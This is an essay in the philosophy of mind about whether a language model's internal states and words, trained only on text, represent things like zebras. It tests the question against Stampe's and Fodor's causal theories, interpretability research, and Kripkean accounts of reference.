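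Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for information about the real world in Meta's Llama-2 language models. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probes accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in position around the world, but only 36 per cent for places in New York City, many of them obscure. Other probes accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in when historical figures died and 89 per cent in when songs, films and books came out.

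The map might have come from the probe rather than the model. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, a probe could learn where the countries are and place every city in the middle of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each city, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the city's true position than it put the city itself. Chance would give 50 per cent. Leaving out the city's country raised the share from 7 to 16 per cent. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. They called this weak evidence that the model itself encodes geography.

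They also found single units whose activation varied with place or date. Setting the activation of one such unit to different values in a smaller Llama-2 model changed the decade the model predicted for the same song, film or book. This shows that the model uses the unit when it predicts dates, but the evidence that it uses a map of the world is less direct.

The prompt "Los Angeles" does not contain the city's coordinates, whereas a list of Othello moves determines the board position. Apart from any hint in the name, the model must have got the information through training, so the experiment is good evidence that training leaves traces in the activations. But it doesn't settle whether the activations are about Los Angeles or about what people write about Los Angeles, because the two usually agree. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh on how *The Lord of the Rings*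 encodes the layout of Middle-earth. If text can encode the layout of an invented place, finding a map in a model's activations does not by itself show a causal connection with a real one, which depends on where the text came from.

### Features, circuits and descriptions

Most of these experiments used small or outdated models. Newer methods work on larger models and rely less on categories that researchers choose in advance. Goldstein and Levinstein survey several of these methods.

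A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers don't specify the features beforehand. In 2024, researchers applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found thousands of features that people could interpret, including some for particular people and things. Many of these features responded to the same subject in several languages and in pictures, and researchers could change the model's output by strengthening them.

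A feature that responded to pictures of zebras and to both the English and Chinese words for them could not represent just one string, since the two words have no characters in common. One could still say that it represents a long list of strings and pictures. Researchers also name features after what activates them, so calling one "the zebra feature" doesn't show that it represents zebras, just as calling a brain state ZEBRA doesn't show that the brain state does.

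Circuit tracing follows the steps by which features produce an answer. Researchers at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for a possible rhyme became active before the model wrote the line ending in that word. It answered some factual questions by combining separately stored facts. It also used many of the same features for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and converted the result into the right language at the end. Tracing gives better evidence that a model uses a state than editing one state at a time does, because it shows what the state contributes at each stage. But the traces run only from the prompt to the output, so they cannot show what connects a feature to anything before the prompt.

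In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues described activation oracles, which are language models trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, oracles can reveal, for example, undesirable tendencies that a model acquired in fine-tuning, and this partially answers the worry that a probe finds information the model doesn't use. I think oracles make one version of that worry worse, because an oracle can add knowledge from its own training text, while a linear probe can add very little. If an oracle answers that an activation is about an African animal with stripes, it may have recovered only the word "zebra" and supplied the rest from its training.

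### Could an experiment separate the text from the world?

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing that the system can exploit, exploiting the information makes the system's relevant behaviour robust, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman concludes that language models have representations in this sense, but takes no position on whether they represent the world or only features of text. The experiments above support that caution, because the location of Los Angeles described in text is also its real location, so an activation that matches one matches the other.

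To tell whether a model's state tracks a property of the text or a property of the world, researchers need cases where the two diverge. Truth provides such cases, since a false sentence can look just like a true one. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes that were supposed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes worked on statements like those in their training set but did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had apparently learned to detect a property of the text that usually goes with truth, something like "a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia". This failure shows a fault in the probes, and the models might still have states that track truth in some other way.

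Tools allow another test. Suppose every web page about the zoo says the pen holds zebras, but a tool reports that a DNA test has identified the animal there as a mule. A model whose states followed the most common text would still treat the animal as a zebra, while one that had learned from many such conflicts which sources to trust would not, and its states would depend more on the animal. The DNA result would still reach the model as text, so a defender of the proximal reading could add it to the list of stimuli, as critics of Fodor did with each new sign of a zebra.

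## Does a text-trained model meet Stampe's and Fodor's conditions?

A sceptic can accept everything researchers have found in the activations of text-trained models and still deny that these activations are about zebras. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) states the sceptic's premise that many language models have no direct contact with the world outside language, because their inputs, outputs and training data are all text. If a state is about zebras only when zebras cause it, it seems to follow that no state of such a model is about zebras.

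Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions in this debate. Two deny that language models refer to anything. On the more moderate of these, a model can learn how words relate to one another, for example that all zebras are animals, but not how words relate to things. Those who attribute reference to models disagree about its source. Some say it comes from how the model's states are arranged, and others say it comes from the people and texts that connect the model with the world. Fodor would have to take the second view, since he denied that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts.

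### Two replies to the sceptic

Goldstein and Levinstein first reply that a long causal chain runs from cats, through people's writing, to a model's activations. This answers any argument that requires the causal connection to be direct. Zebras don't act directly on a zoo visitor's brain either, since only light from them reaches the retina.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related point with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network trained on the recordings of millions of people learns to predict how a recording continues. Its data are much richer than text, but it has no more direct access to things than a language model does, because both just predict the next item in a stored sequence. The difference in data would still matter for painted mules, because a recording of the zoo visit includes the mule's long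 ears even if the visitor didn't notice them, while a written report includes only what the visitor wrote down.

The first reply leaves open which link in the causal chain the state represents, and Landau and Keren point out that correlation alone can't settle this. Zebras are one of many candidates, because the chain from a zebra to ZEBRA also passes through the visitor's eyes, the visitor's belief and the typed sentence, and a very similar chain starts from a painted mule.

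The second reply is that theories of representation must allow for several kinds of causal link, including the one between a barometer reading and a storm, which share a cause. Goldstein and Levinstein credit the example to Stampe, but on his formula the reading can represent only the air pressure, and Fodor's first condition excludes the storm too. So this reply helps only if we replace both theories with an informational one. Allowing this kind of link also adds candidates for what a term represents. Tourists who write about zebras often photograph them as well, so if ZEBRA can represent something that merely shares a cause with it, we have to explain why it doesn't represent the photographs.

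Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020). Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. It learns to imitate one of them without ever seeing the islands. The other person then invents a catapult and wants to discuss it. Sceptics say that the octopus can't represent the catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong opinion on this, but they say that the octopus clearly carries information about the catapult because it can predict what people will say about it, which the sceptics deny.

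Their better suggestion is that the octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Fodor could welcome this, since he thought an astronomer's theory could connect a mark on a photographic plate with a star. But a hypothesis about catapults already has content, and a causal theorist would still have to explain how the octopus's states got that content.

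Neither reply tests a model against Stampe's or Fodor's conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the two theories in a footnote but don't apply the conditions one by one. The arguments below apply them to text, and are new except where a source is cited.

### Which conditions are optimal for a language model?

On Stampe's formula, ZEBRA represents zebras if zebras and nothing else would cause it under optimal conditions. Conditions might count as optimal when the prompt is true, the training text is true, or the model predicts the next word well.

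Suppose first that the prompt must be true. If "I'm looking at a zebra" is true, there is a zebra in front of the user, but "There are no wild zebras in Norway" is also true, and it presumably activates ZEBRA when no zebra is present. We could admit only true reports of what the user is looking at, but "That animal isn't a zebra" may be such a report. If we then admit only true reports that a zebra is there, we are choosing the conditions to suit the meaning we want ZEBRA to have.

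Truth is also a semantic notion, because whether a prompt is true depends on what its words mean. The account explains the model's content by the content of what people write, so it isn't circular. But it can meet Fodor's demand for a naturalised theory only if another theory explains what people's words and thoughts mean. The account also suggests that the content of ZEBRA is derived.

Now suppose that the training text must be true. Imagine that Lakeside Zoo has painted its mules to look like zebras and fooled the public, so nearly everything people write about the zoo mentions its zebras. A user types "The striped animals at Lakeside Zoo are", and ZEBRA becomes active just before the model writes "zebras". A model trained only on true statements would have learned that the animals are mules. By this standard, the actual response is a mistake about animals.

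A model trained only on true text can still be given false prompts, so we would need to require both true training text and true prompts. Training only on true text would also have given the model different weights. Stampe's formula concerns what would cause this state in good conditions, and a network with different weights may have no state that is clearly the same one. Cummins's point that an idealised visual system would be a different system applies here too.

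The third possibility, good prediction, is the only one we can describe without mentioning truth or meaning. Training usually penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text token that actually came next. Suppose that 98 per cent of texts that begin like the user's prompt continue with "zebras" and 2 per cent with "mules". For simplicity, treat each word as one text token and ignore other continuations. Then:

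> average penalty = −(0.98 × ln *p*("zebras") + 0.02 × ln *p*("mules"))

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.10, when the model gives "zebras" a probability of 0.98 and "mules" 0.02. If it reversed these probabilities, and so favoured the true answer, the penalty would be about 3.83. So ZEBRA is working properly, by the standard of good prediction, when it responds to the prompt about Lakeside Zoo. It seems to represent something about text, perhaps that people would go on to mention zebras.

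| Optimal condition | Does describing it require a notion of meaning? | What ZEBRA would represent |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt truly reports that a zebra is there | Yes | A zebra near the writer |
| The training text and the prompt are true | Yes | Zebras, if we can discount the text itself as a cause |
| The model predicts the next word well | No | A kind of text |

If language models have content, it might not match any ordinary concept. In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such content may be partly or wholly alien to us because the models' training differs so much from human learning.

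We could try to choose among the conditions by asking what function ZEBRA has. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest using evolution to specify Stampe's normal conditions, and they treat training as a kind of selection. On their account, an arrangement of weights has the function of reducing the errors that training penalises. For a model trained only on prediction, this favours the third condition.

They also argue that a model might represent the world as a means of predicting text. That seems possible, since a model could track both that the animals at Lakeside Zoo are mules and that people call them zebras. Regular patterns in people's writing are enough to explain why ZEBRA reduces errors, even if those patterns exist only because there are zebras to write about. Such patterns also explain why a state that responds to text about unicorns reduces errors, although there are no unicorns.

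Fine-tuning may change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when developers fine-tune a model for factual accuracy, the model's success depends on how things are, not just on what people write. But raters fooled by Lakeside Zoo would still reward the answer "zebras". To rule this out, we would have to require that the raters know the facts, which again relies on states that already have content, in this case the raters' knowledge.

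The distality problem remains even under the conditions that favour zebras. Whenever a zebra causes ZEBRA in a text-trained model, a string of text also causes it. Stampe's formula requires that nothing else cause the state, so it excludes zebras as the content of ZEBRA unless we can find a reason to discount the string.

### Fodor's three easier conditions

Fodor's theory doesn't need a list of good conditions. A text-trained model can fairly easily meet three of his four conditions from 1990, although they raise some questions about which causes count.

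Fodor's first condition requires a law that zebras cause ZEBRA. A zebra can affect the model only if someone sees it and writes about it, and someone gives the text to the model. So the law holds only if there are people who speak a suitable language and use the model. Fodor could accept this, since he allowed that psychological laws have many exceptions and that a botanist can connect elms with a man's thoughts about them.

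The second condition requires that some zebras have actually caused ZEBRA. The model meets it when a visitor types a question about a zebra in the next pen. It probably also met the condition during training, when it processed text by people who had seen zebras. But companies run many copies of a model with the same weights. If each copy counts as a separate system, a new copy fails this condition until someone tells it about a zebra they have seen. Fodor's 1994 theory avoids this odd result because it doesn't require zebras to have actually caused ZEBRA.

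The fourth condition requires something other than a zebra to cause ZEBRA as well, as a question about striped African animals can. On the strict reading, some tokenings of ZEBRA must have no zebra among their causes. But zebras influenced the training text, which shaped the weights, so they are part of the causal history of every tokening. If that history counts, ZEBRA fails the fourth condition. If only the causes of the current prompt count, ZEBRA passes, but a defender can't then use the training text to show that it meets the second condition.

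Counting only the causes of the prompt seems more reasonable. A person who saw a zebra in childhood may think of zebras forty years later because of a crossword clue, and we wouldn't normally say that the childhood zebra caused that particular thought.

### Renaming zebras

The third condition, asymmetric dependence, is much harder to meet. It requires that everything else that actually causes ZEBRA, including strings of text, does so only because zebras cause it.

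We can adapt the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case of the single retinal pattern to text by imagining a very simple model in which only the string "zebra" activates ZEBRA.

Suppose everyone starts calling zebras "dorfels". A visitor who sees a zebra now types "dorfel", which doesn't activate ZEBRA in the model, so zebras no longer cause ZEBRA. The string "zebra" still does, for example when somebody copies out a page of an old book. If instead the string stopped activating ZEBRA, zebras would stop causing it too, because they caused it only through the string. The law connecting zebras to ZEBRA therefore depends on the law connecting the string to ZEBRA, but not the other way round, so the law about the string is basic.

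In this simple model, only the string "zebra" causes ZEBRA. As with the retinal pattern, it therefore doesn't follow that ZEBRA means the string, and Fodor's conditions give the state no content.

### When the word stops working

Suppose that ZEBRA responds to descriptions and, like some features in larger models, to several languages. If researchers disable the effect of the string "zebra", the French word "zèbre" and the phrase "a striped African relative of the horse" still activate ZEBRA. Zebras continue to cause ZEBRA through French speakers and through people who describe what they see, so the zebra law doesn't depend on any one string. The law could also survive the renaming, because a visitor might type, "There's a dorfel in this pen, a striped animal like a small horse."

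However, the string laws don't depend on the zebra law either. A model with fixed weights responds to the old strings as before, whatever happens to zebras or to people's names for them. So no law is basic, just as none is for people who recognise an animal by many sights and sounds.

Fodor's reply that no fixed, finite list of stimuli would suffice fails for a text-trained model for the same reason it failed for an image classifier. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on prompt length can receive only a finite number of prompts.

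### When writers make mistakes

Some visitors to Lakeside Zoo see painted mules and type "I'm looking at a zebra". Painted mules cause ZEBRA in the model, but only because the visitors mistake them for zebras. If the visitors learned to test the paint, mules would stop causing ZEBRA and zebras would still cause it. If the sight of a zebra made visitors type "antelope", the sight of a well-painted mule would too. So the law linking painted mules to ZEBRA depends on the law linking zebras to ZEBRA, and not the other way round.

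The text-trained model does better here than an image classifier. Neither can test whether an animal's stripes are painted, and nothing in the classifier's present responses makes zebras more basic than painted mules. But the people who write the text-trained model's prompts can test for paint, and they are part of the causal chain between the animals and ZEBRA. If an expert can serve as an instrument, as Fodor thought, so can these writers.

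A text-trained model's ability to distinguish kinds of things depends partly on whether the writers whose text it was trained on can distinguish them. If no writer can tell jadeite from nephrite, no prompt is likely to separate the two laws that link these minerals to the model's JADE.

The following table sets out the effect of each change:

| Change | Do zebras cause ZEBRA? | Does the string "zebra"? | Do painted mules? |
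|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People rename zebras, and the model responds only to "zebra" | No | Yes | No |
| People rename zebras, and the model also responds to descriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "zebra" stops activating ZEBRA, but descriptions and other languages still do | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writers learn to recognise painted mules | Yes | Yes | No |

The model's response to painted mules therefore depends asymmetrically on its response to zebras, but its response to strings does not. Fodor's theory would count the response to a painted mule as a false representation of a zebra only if the response to strings also depended asymmetrically on the response to zebras.

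### When could the zebra law be basic?

For the zebra law to be basic, each string would have to activate ZEBRA only because of its connection with zebras. If that connection broke, the string would have to stop activating ZEBRA immediately.

Something similar can happen within a single prompt. A user might explain that the keepers at a zoo call their striped golf cart "the zebra", and then write, "I've parked the zebra." A capable model should take the second sentence to be about a cart, and "zebra" might then activate ZEBRA less than usual. If a user explains that people now call zebras dorfels, "dorfel" might activate ZEBRA. Using information in the prompt without any change in the weights is called in-context learning, and Coelho Mollo and Millière mention it as one reason for optimism that models can connect with the world.

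In-context learning gives Fodor some of what he needs, because the model's disposition to reinterpret the word exists now. But the model's response depends on the user's explanation, not on zebras. If the user were lying and had really parked a trailer with a zebra in it, the word would lose its effect in the same way. A critic can therefore describe the whole case using laws about longer strings.

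The evidence for the zebra law would be stronger if the model rejected the user's explanation when several other sources contradicted it. A model that did this reliably would depend less on any one source, and its state would follow what the sources had in common. But it would still respond only to text, so Fodor would need to show that breaking the zebra law is a smaller change than breaking the connection between zebras and all these texts.

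### Can training history help?

A defender may reply, largely correctly, that the string "zebra" activates ZEBRA only because writers used it for zebras. But Fodor requires the dependence to hold at one time. He thereby excludes cases like Pavlov's bell, which made the dog salivate only because food had done so. The model meets this requirement even less well than the dog. The dog would eventually stop responding to a bell that no longer came before food, while a model with fixed weights would keep responding to "zebra" even after people renamed zebras. Developers could then retrain it, but Fodor requires the law linking the string to ZEBRA to fail as soon as the law linking zebras to ZEBRA does.

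For Fodor, training can matter only through the dispositions it produces. It may have given the model a single state that many different strings activate and an ability to reinterpret words in context. These are present facts about the model, but they don't make the zebra law basic.

Prinz's requirement of a first cause, which Artiga criticised, gives history a larger role. But a first cause for ZEBRA is hard to identify in a language model. Training changes the weights slightly in response to a vast number of texts, so there may be no first moment when ZEBRA exists. The first text to contribute might have been about something else with stripes, such as a sofa.

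Søgaard raises a different problem for accounts that rely on history. Some philosophers hold that a language model acquires reference only through further training with human feedback. If this training left a model's weights unchanged because they were already optimal, their view would imply that the resulting chatbot refers to things and the original model doesn't, although the two are identical. Søgaard thinks this is absurd, especially since people copy models all the time. If we set aside actual causes, Fodor's third condition gives a more plausible result, because the same dependences among laws would hold for both models as long as their users were alike.

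### Editing the activation

Researchers can edit a model's activations to make ZEBRA occur, which raises the microelectrode objection again. Once someone has done so, ZEBRA has had an actual cause that doesn't depend on zebras, so it fails Fodor's third condition.

Goldstein and Levinstein use these edits as evidence for representation. In 1975 Fodor required a genuine representation to have causal powers, and editing an activation shows that it affects the model's output. But editing also violates the condition he added later, so his conditions no longer support any content for ZEBRA, even though editing gives us the best evidence that a model uses it.

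This seems to be a fault in the condition rather than a discovery about the model. We could apply the condition only to unedited copies, but then two copies with the same weights could differ because someone experimented on one of them last week. As with the microelectrode, Stampe can exclude the edit by appealing to optimal conditions, but Fodor can't.

Editing lets researchers carry out some of the changes that philosophers had to imagine. Goldstein and Levinstein mention ablation, which deactivates chosen units, and concept erasure, which removes information about a concept from the activations. Researchers could use similar methods to suppress the effect of "zebra" and then measure how strongly "zèbre" and various descriptions still activate ZEBRA. They couldn't rename zebras this way, because that change happens outside the network. But we already know that renaming wouldn't change how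 a model with fixed weights responds to each string.

### The reader who has never seen a zebra

Suppose a woman has never seen a zebra or a picture of one, and knows about them only from books. Most people would say she can think about zebras. If text is enough to connect her with zebras, why isn't it enough for a language model?

Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, diagrams, instruments and other people. But a language model depends on such sources completely, which they consider a substantial difference. Stampe's and Fodor's theories help to explain why this difference matters.

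The reader has seen horses and stripes, so if a zebra walked into her garden, she would probably think ZEBRA. The zebra would cause ZEBRA in her without any words passing between them at the time, and this would happen even if everyone had started calling zebras dorfels. On Fodor's 1994 theory, this kind of connection can count even if she never meets a zebra. A zebra standing beside the computers that run a text-trained model would have no effect on the model's ZEBRA unless someone typed something about it.

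We can also describe optimal conditions for her in the usual way, such as daylight and a short distance. They may not exclude every painted mule, but they are conditions for seeing an animal. If she suspected that a book had described painted mules by mistake, she could visit a zoo and look, instead of only comparing the book with other texts.

She is more like the model when it comes to things she couldn't recognise. If she has read about elms but can't tell one from a beech, she depends on experts, although she can still take a leaf to a botanist. If an ancient city has disappeared, she can't see it under any viewing conditions. Apart from any ruins, her only connection with it may be what other people have written, which puts her in much the same position as the model.

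It would be strange to conclude that she can't think about the city, and Fodor's conditions don't imply that she can't, because they are only sufficient for meaning. Her thought may get its content in another way. For the same reason, the model's failure to meet the conditions doesn't show that ZEBRA has no content. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) starts from the words that people pass on to one another. It draws on a theory in which an initial event attaches the word "zebra" to zebras, and later speakers inherit the connection from earlier ones.

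## If these conditions fail, could a text-trained model still refer to the world?

Stampe's and Fodor's conditions concern inner states. Whether the word "zebra" in a text-trained model's output refers to zebras is a separate question. For example, the name on a road sign refers to a town even though the sign has no inner states, and an animal can presumably have a state about its food without having any words.

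However, marks that look like words don't always refer. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch gives the example of a program that prints random letters and happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher". Koch denies that the program has produced a sentence of English, let alone one about Kripke. A model's sentences are much less accidental, but nobody wrote them the way somebody wrote the road sign.

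### Words with a history

Most optimists about models rely on a theory of names that Saul Kripke, the philosopher in Koch's example, published in 1980. In this theory, an initial "baptism" attaches a name to its bearer, and other people then pick up the name and pass it on. Someone at the end of this chain can refer to the bearer without having met him or knowing anything true about him.

In 2024, Mandelkern and Linzen applied this idea to language models. In their example, Luke reads on a web page that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats it. In fact Gödel proved this, so the only thing Luke believes about Peano is false. But he has still said something about Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other people to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a model's inputs as "strings of symbols with certain natural histories that connect them to their referents"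 (quoted in Ostertag, *Language Models and Externalism*). They suggest that if such a history is enough for Luke to refer to Peano, it may be enough for a model.

This view easily handles the case of Lakeside Zoo, the imaginary zoo that fooled the public with painted mules. Suppose a model prints "The striped animals at Lakeside Zoo are zebras". The word "zebras" refers to zebras because of how English speakers have used it, so the sentence is false. The model doesn't need its own solution to the disjunction problem, since its word refers to whatever the community's word refers to. The view also handles the renaming of zebras as "dorfels". If a model goes on printing "zebra", the word still refers to zebras, as it does in an old book.

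The view keeps a causal condition but applies it to words. It requires zebras to have played a part in the history of the word "zebra", but not to cause a particular state in each user of the word, which Stampe and Fodor would require. Because the condition applies to words, the view implies nothing about ZEBRA, the model's inner state. It also assumes that the community's word already refers to zebras and not to zebras-or-painted-mules, and some other theory has to explain why it does.

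### Does a model take over the word from anyone?

Kripke held that a person who hears a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. If he heard "Napoleon" and decided to give the name to his pet aardvark, his use of it would not refer to the French emperor. Ostertag concludes that on Kripke's theory a model can take part in the chain only if it has intentions of this kind.

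Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection and replied that the intention must be very slight, because most people could not describe it if asked. It may be only a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admitted that they had no clear argument that models can have even this intention, but they knew of none that models can't.

Koch assumes that current models have no mental states like ours, but argues that their words can still refer to things in the world, because reference requires no intention that the models cannot form. On his account, a model's words inherit their reference from its training data because training preserves it. He claims this for names and for "paradigm terms", roughly words like "water" that people explain by pointing to samples. His claim is about what the words refer to, not what a model might intend to refer to by using them.

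This suggestion has some merit. In Kripke's account, a speaker's intention to keep a name's reference ties new uses of the name to earlier ones. Training does something similar, since it adjusts the weights whenever the model's predictions differ from what people wrote. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" has stopped following the earlier use of the name, whereas a model that called aardvarks "Napoleon" would be making the kind of error that training reduces.

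But the same reasoning applies to much simpler programs. A phone that suggests the next word from a table of frequencies also follows earlier use, so its suggestions would refer too. Koch could accept this, since even the words on a road sign refer, and a sign is simpler than a phone. But we would then learn very little about a system from the fact that its words refer.

Baggio and Murphy, in another reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, accepted the argument for a narrow class of expressions such as names, but objected to extending it to language in general. Unlike "Peano", the word "usually" was never attached to an object in a baptism, so its chain of use must preserve something other than a link to a bearer.

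### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Ostertag's second objection concerns the first link in the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth because each liquid was part of the word's history on its own planet. Ostertag accepts that this distinguishes H₂O from XYZ, but objects that it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Wherever people have used the word in the presence of H₂O, oxygen was there too, so the word's history leads back to both.

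One solution he considers is that ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, who would not call a sample of pure oxygen "water". But chemists use the word differently for different purposes. A chemist who needs warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature will accept almost any water, but one studying the effects of isotopes won't. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and it's hard to see how they could pick these out without beliefs or intentions, which the simple historical view was supposed to avoid relying on.

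One could object that a theory of reference need only explain why "water" refers to H₂O, and that Ostertag has replaced this question with a harder one. He replies that tracing the word back to H₂O doesn't explain why it refers to H₂O, because the word can also be traced back to oxygen.

This seems right as an objection to the claim that history alone determines what a word refers to. Fodor faced the same difficulty when he had to say that water causes WATER *as* H₂O, and Quine's rabbits and rabbit parts are another example. But it isn't an objection to models in particular, because people's use of "water" has the same history. If something else, such as a speaker's intention, excludes oxygen at the start of the chain, a model might inherit the word's reference, as Luke inherited the reference of "Peano" without having to fix it. Whether it can depends on the first objection. Ostertag accepts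 that models' words could in principle refer if models can have referential intentions or if deference is unnecessary, but he doubts that either is true.

### Could the designers supply the intention?

If a model has no intentions, its words might still refer to things because of the intentions of the people who made it. When a ticket machine displays "Platform 2", the message refers to a platform because the machine's designers meant it to. Developers likewise intend a chatbot to produce English sentences that users will understand in the usual way.

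But the designers of the ticket machine chose its messages, whereas nobody chose the sentences a model prints. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar contrast with a photocopier. A photocopy gets its meaning from whoever wrote the original, but most of a model's sentences are new, and we can't equate their meaning with anything a particular person has thought or said.

A defender can answer that a general intention is enough. The developers intend the output to count as English, and the conventions of English then determine what its words refer to. This is quite plausible for "Zebras live in Africa". It is less plausible for "A bat is stuck in the window", because "bat" has two meanings in English and the developers, who know nothing about the conversation, have no intention that favours either. The user's prompt may settle which meaning is appropriate, but then the developers' intentions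 are not enough on their own.

On this view, the words a model prints have derived content, which is no great drawback, since printed words generally do. The view replaces the causal condition on the machine with a condition on its makers, whose own thoughts about zebras still need an explanation. It can't be extended to a feature like ZEBRA, because developers don't usually choose a model's features, and researchers often discover them only after training.

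### Bats, boots and red glasses

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that neither history nor design is enough to give a language model's outputs meaning. They reason that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. If a model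 printed the same sentence without any intention, there would be no fact about which kind of bat the sentence was about.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", we naturally take "She" to mean Maya, but if we know that Sita can't see far without her glasses, we may take it to mean Sita.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this problem affects all expressions, not only ambiguous ones, because any string of letters could have had many different meanings. Conventions determine which meaning it has, and they vary between communities. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in Britain but means something to wear in Canada. A speaker therefore has to adopt one set of conventions, which requires beliefs about what words mean and an intention to communicate something.

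They don't require speakers to think about conventions, which small children can't do, because the attitudes may be implicit. On their account, a person has implicit beliefs about what words mean by having a system of concepts that corresponds to the words and reflects their meanings. A person implicitly intends to say that there is a flying mammal in the window if the thought that there is one explains why the person says so.

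Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think a model couldn't have implicit attitudes of this kind. Software splits text into tokens according to how often sequences of letters occur, so the tokens need not be units of meaning. The model receives the same numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Networks of the same type can process images or proteins, and nothing in the numbers indicates that they stand for language. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about which tokens tend to follow which.

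The point about "bat" applies only to the numbers the model starts with. Successive layers revise these numbers based on the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" can differ between a sentence about cricket and one about caves. The comparison with proteins would also count against the brain, because neurons receive much the same kind of signal whether it began in the eye or the ear. We also can't infer what a model develops internally from what its training rewards. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, used many of the same features for a concept in several languages. A feature that corresponds to a concept and helps to explain the output is at least a candidate for an implicit attitude, on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own description.

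They have a better argument, based on how programs select the next word. The selection is usually partly random, so a model may give a true answer to a question on one occasion and a false answer on another. Sita can also choose between different words, but all her options express the belief she wants to communicate. If chance determines whether a model prints that the animals at Lakeside Zoo are zebras or that they are mules, it is hard to believe that the model intended to say either. This objection is convincing when the answers conflict, but much less so when they differ only in wording.

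Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the premise, from causal theories of reference, that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what words refer to, and they add that intentions do too. They also allow that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's meaningless output. In Grice's terms, the output might be like smoke, from which we can learn that there is a fire even though smoke isn't a statement that there is one. But the second premise of their argument depends on what a model's inner states are about. If a model had a state about flying mammals, and this state led it to print "bat", the argument would be much weaker.

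### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's 2020 octopus thought experiment belongs to the same debate, because they too understood meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. In it, an octopus learns to imitate a castaway by listening in on a telegraph cable. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't connect "coconut" with coconuts because it has never been on land.

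The octopus story contains two arguments. The first is Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked about something new, such as the catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current language models often answer such questions plausibly, and a superintelligent octopus would presumably do even better, so they assume for the sake of argument that it is never found out. The second and more important argument appeals to the intuition, which many people still have under this assumption, that the octopus's messages mean only what the castaways read into them.

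The octopus's lack of contact with coconuts may not explain this reaction, since Luke has had no contact with Peano either. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's story, the octopus probably doesn't realise that the signals have a meaning. If it instead guessed that they stand for something, and decided to use "coconut" for whatever the castaways use it for, it would have the intention that Kripke required. It would then be natural to say that its word refers to coconuts, though it has never encountered one. If so, the original octopus fails to refer because it doesn't defer to the castaways, and its life under water matters only indirectly.

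*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the sceptic's case that a model learns patterns in how people describe the world, but not the patterns in the world that they are describing. For example, during training it learns that "Paris" tends to occur with "France" and "capital".

Patterns among words differ from patterns among things, but the first can carry information about the second. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the arrangement of words often follows the arrangement of things, since people tend to relate events in the order they happened and to mention related things close together. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to recover the approximate positions of cities from the activations of a model trained only on text. The sceptic can still reply that carrying information about a city is not enough to be about it, as Fodor's example of the coin in his pocket showed.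 Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training can provide what is missing.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to other entries, never to the things the words stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about neural networks, which work on vectors (ordered lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They call it the vector grounding problem.

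"Grounding" has several meanings in this debate. It can refer to a connection between a word and a sensory image, between one word and others, between what two speakers take each other to mean, or between a word and a store of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière set all of these aside because each connects one representation with another and leaves open how representations connect to the world. They are looking for a connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only this kind is relevant but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

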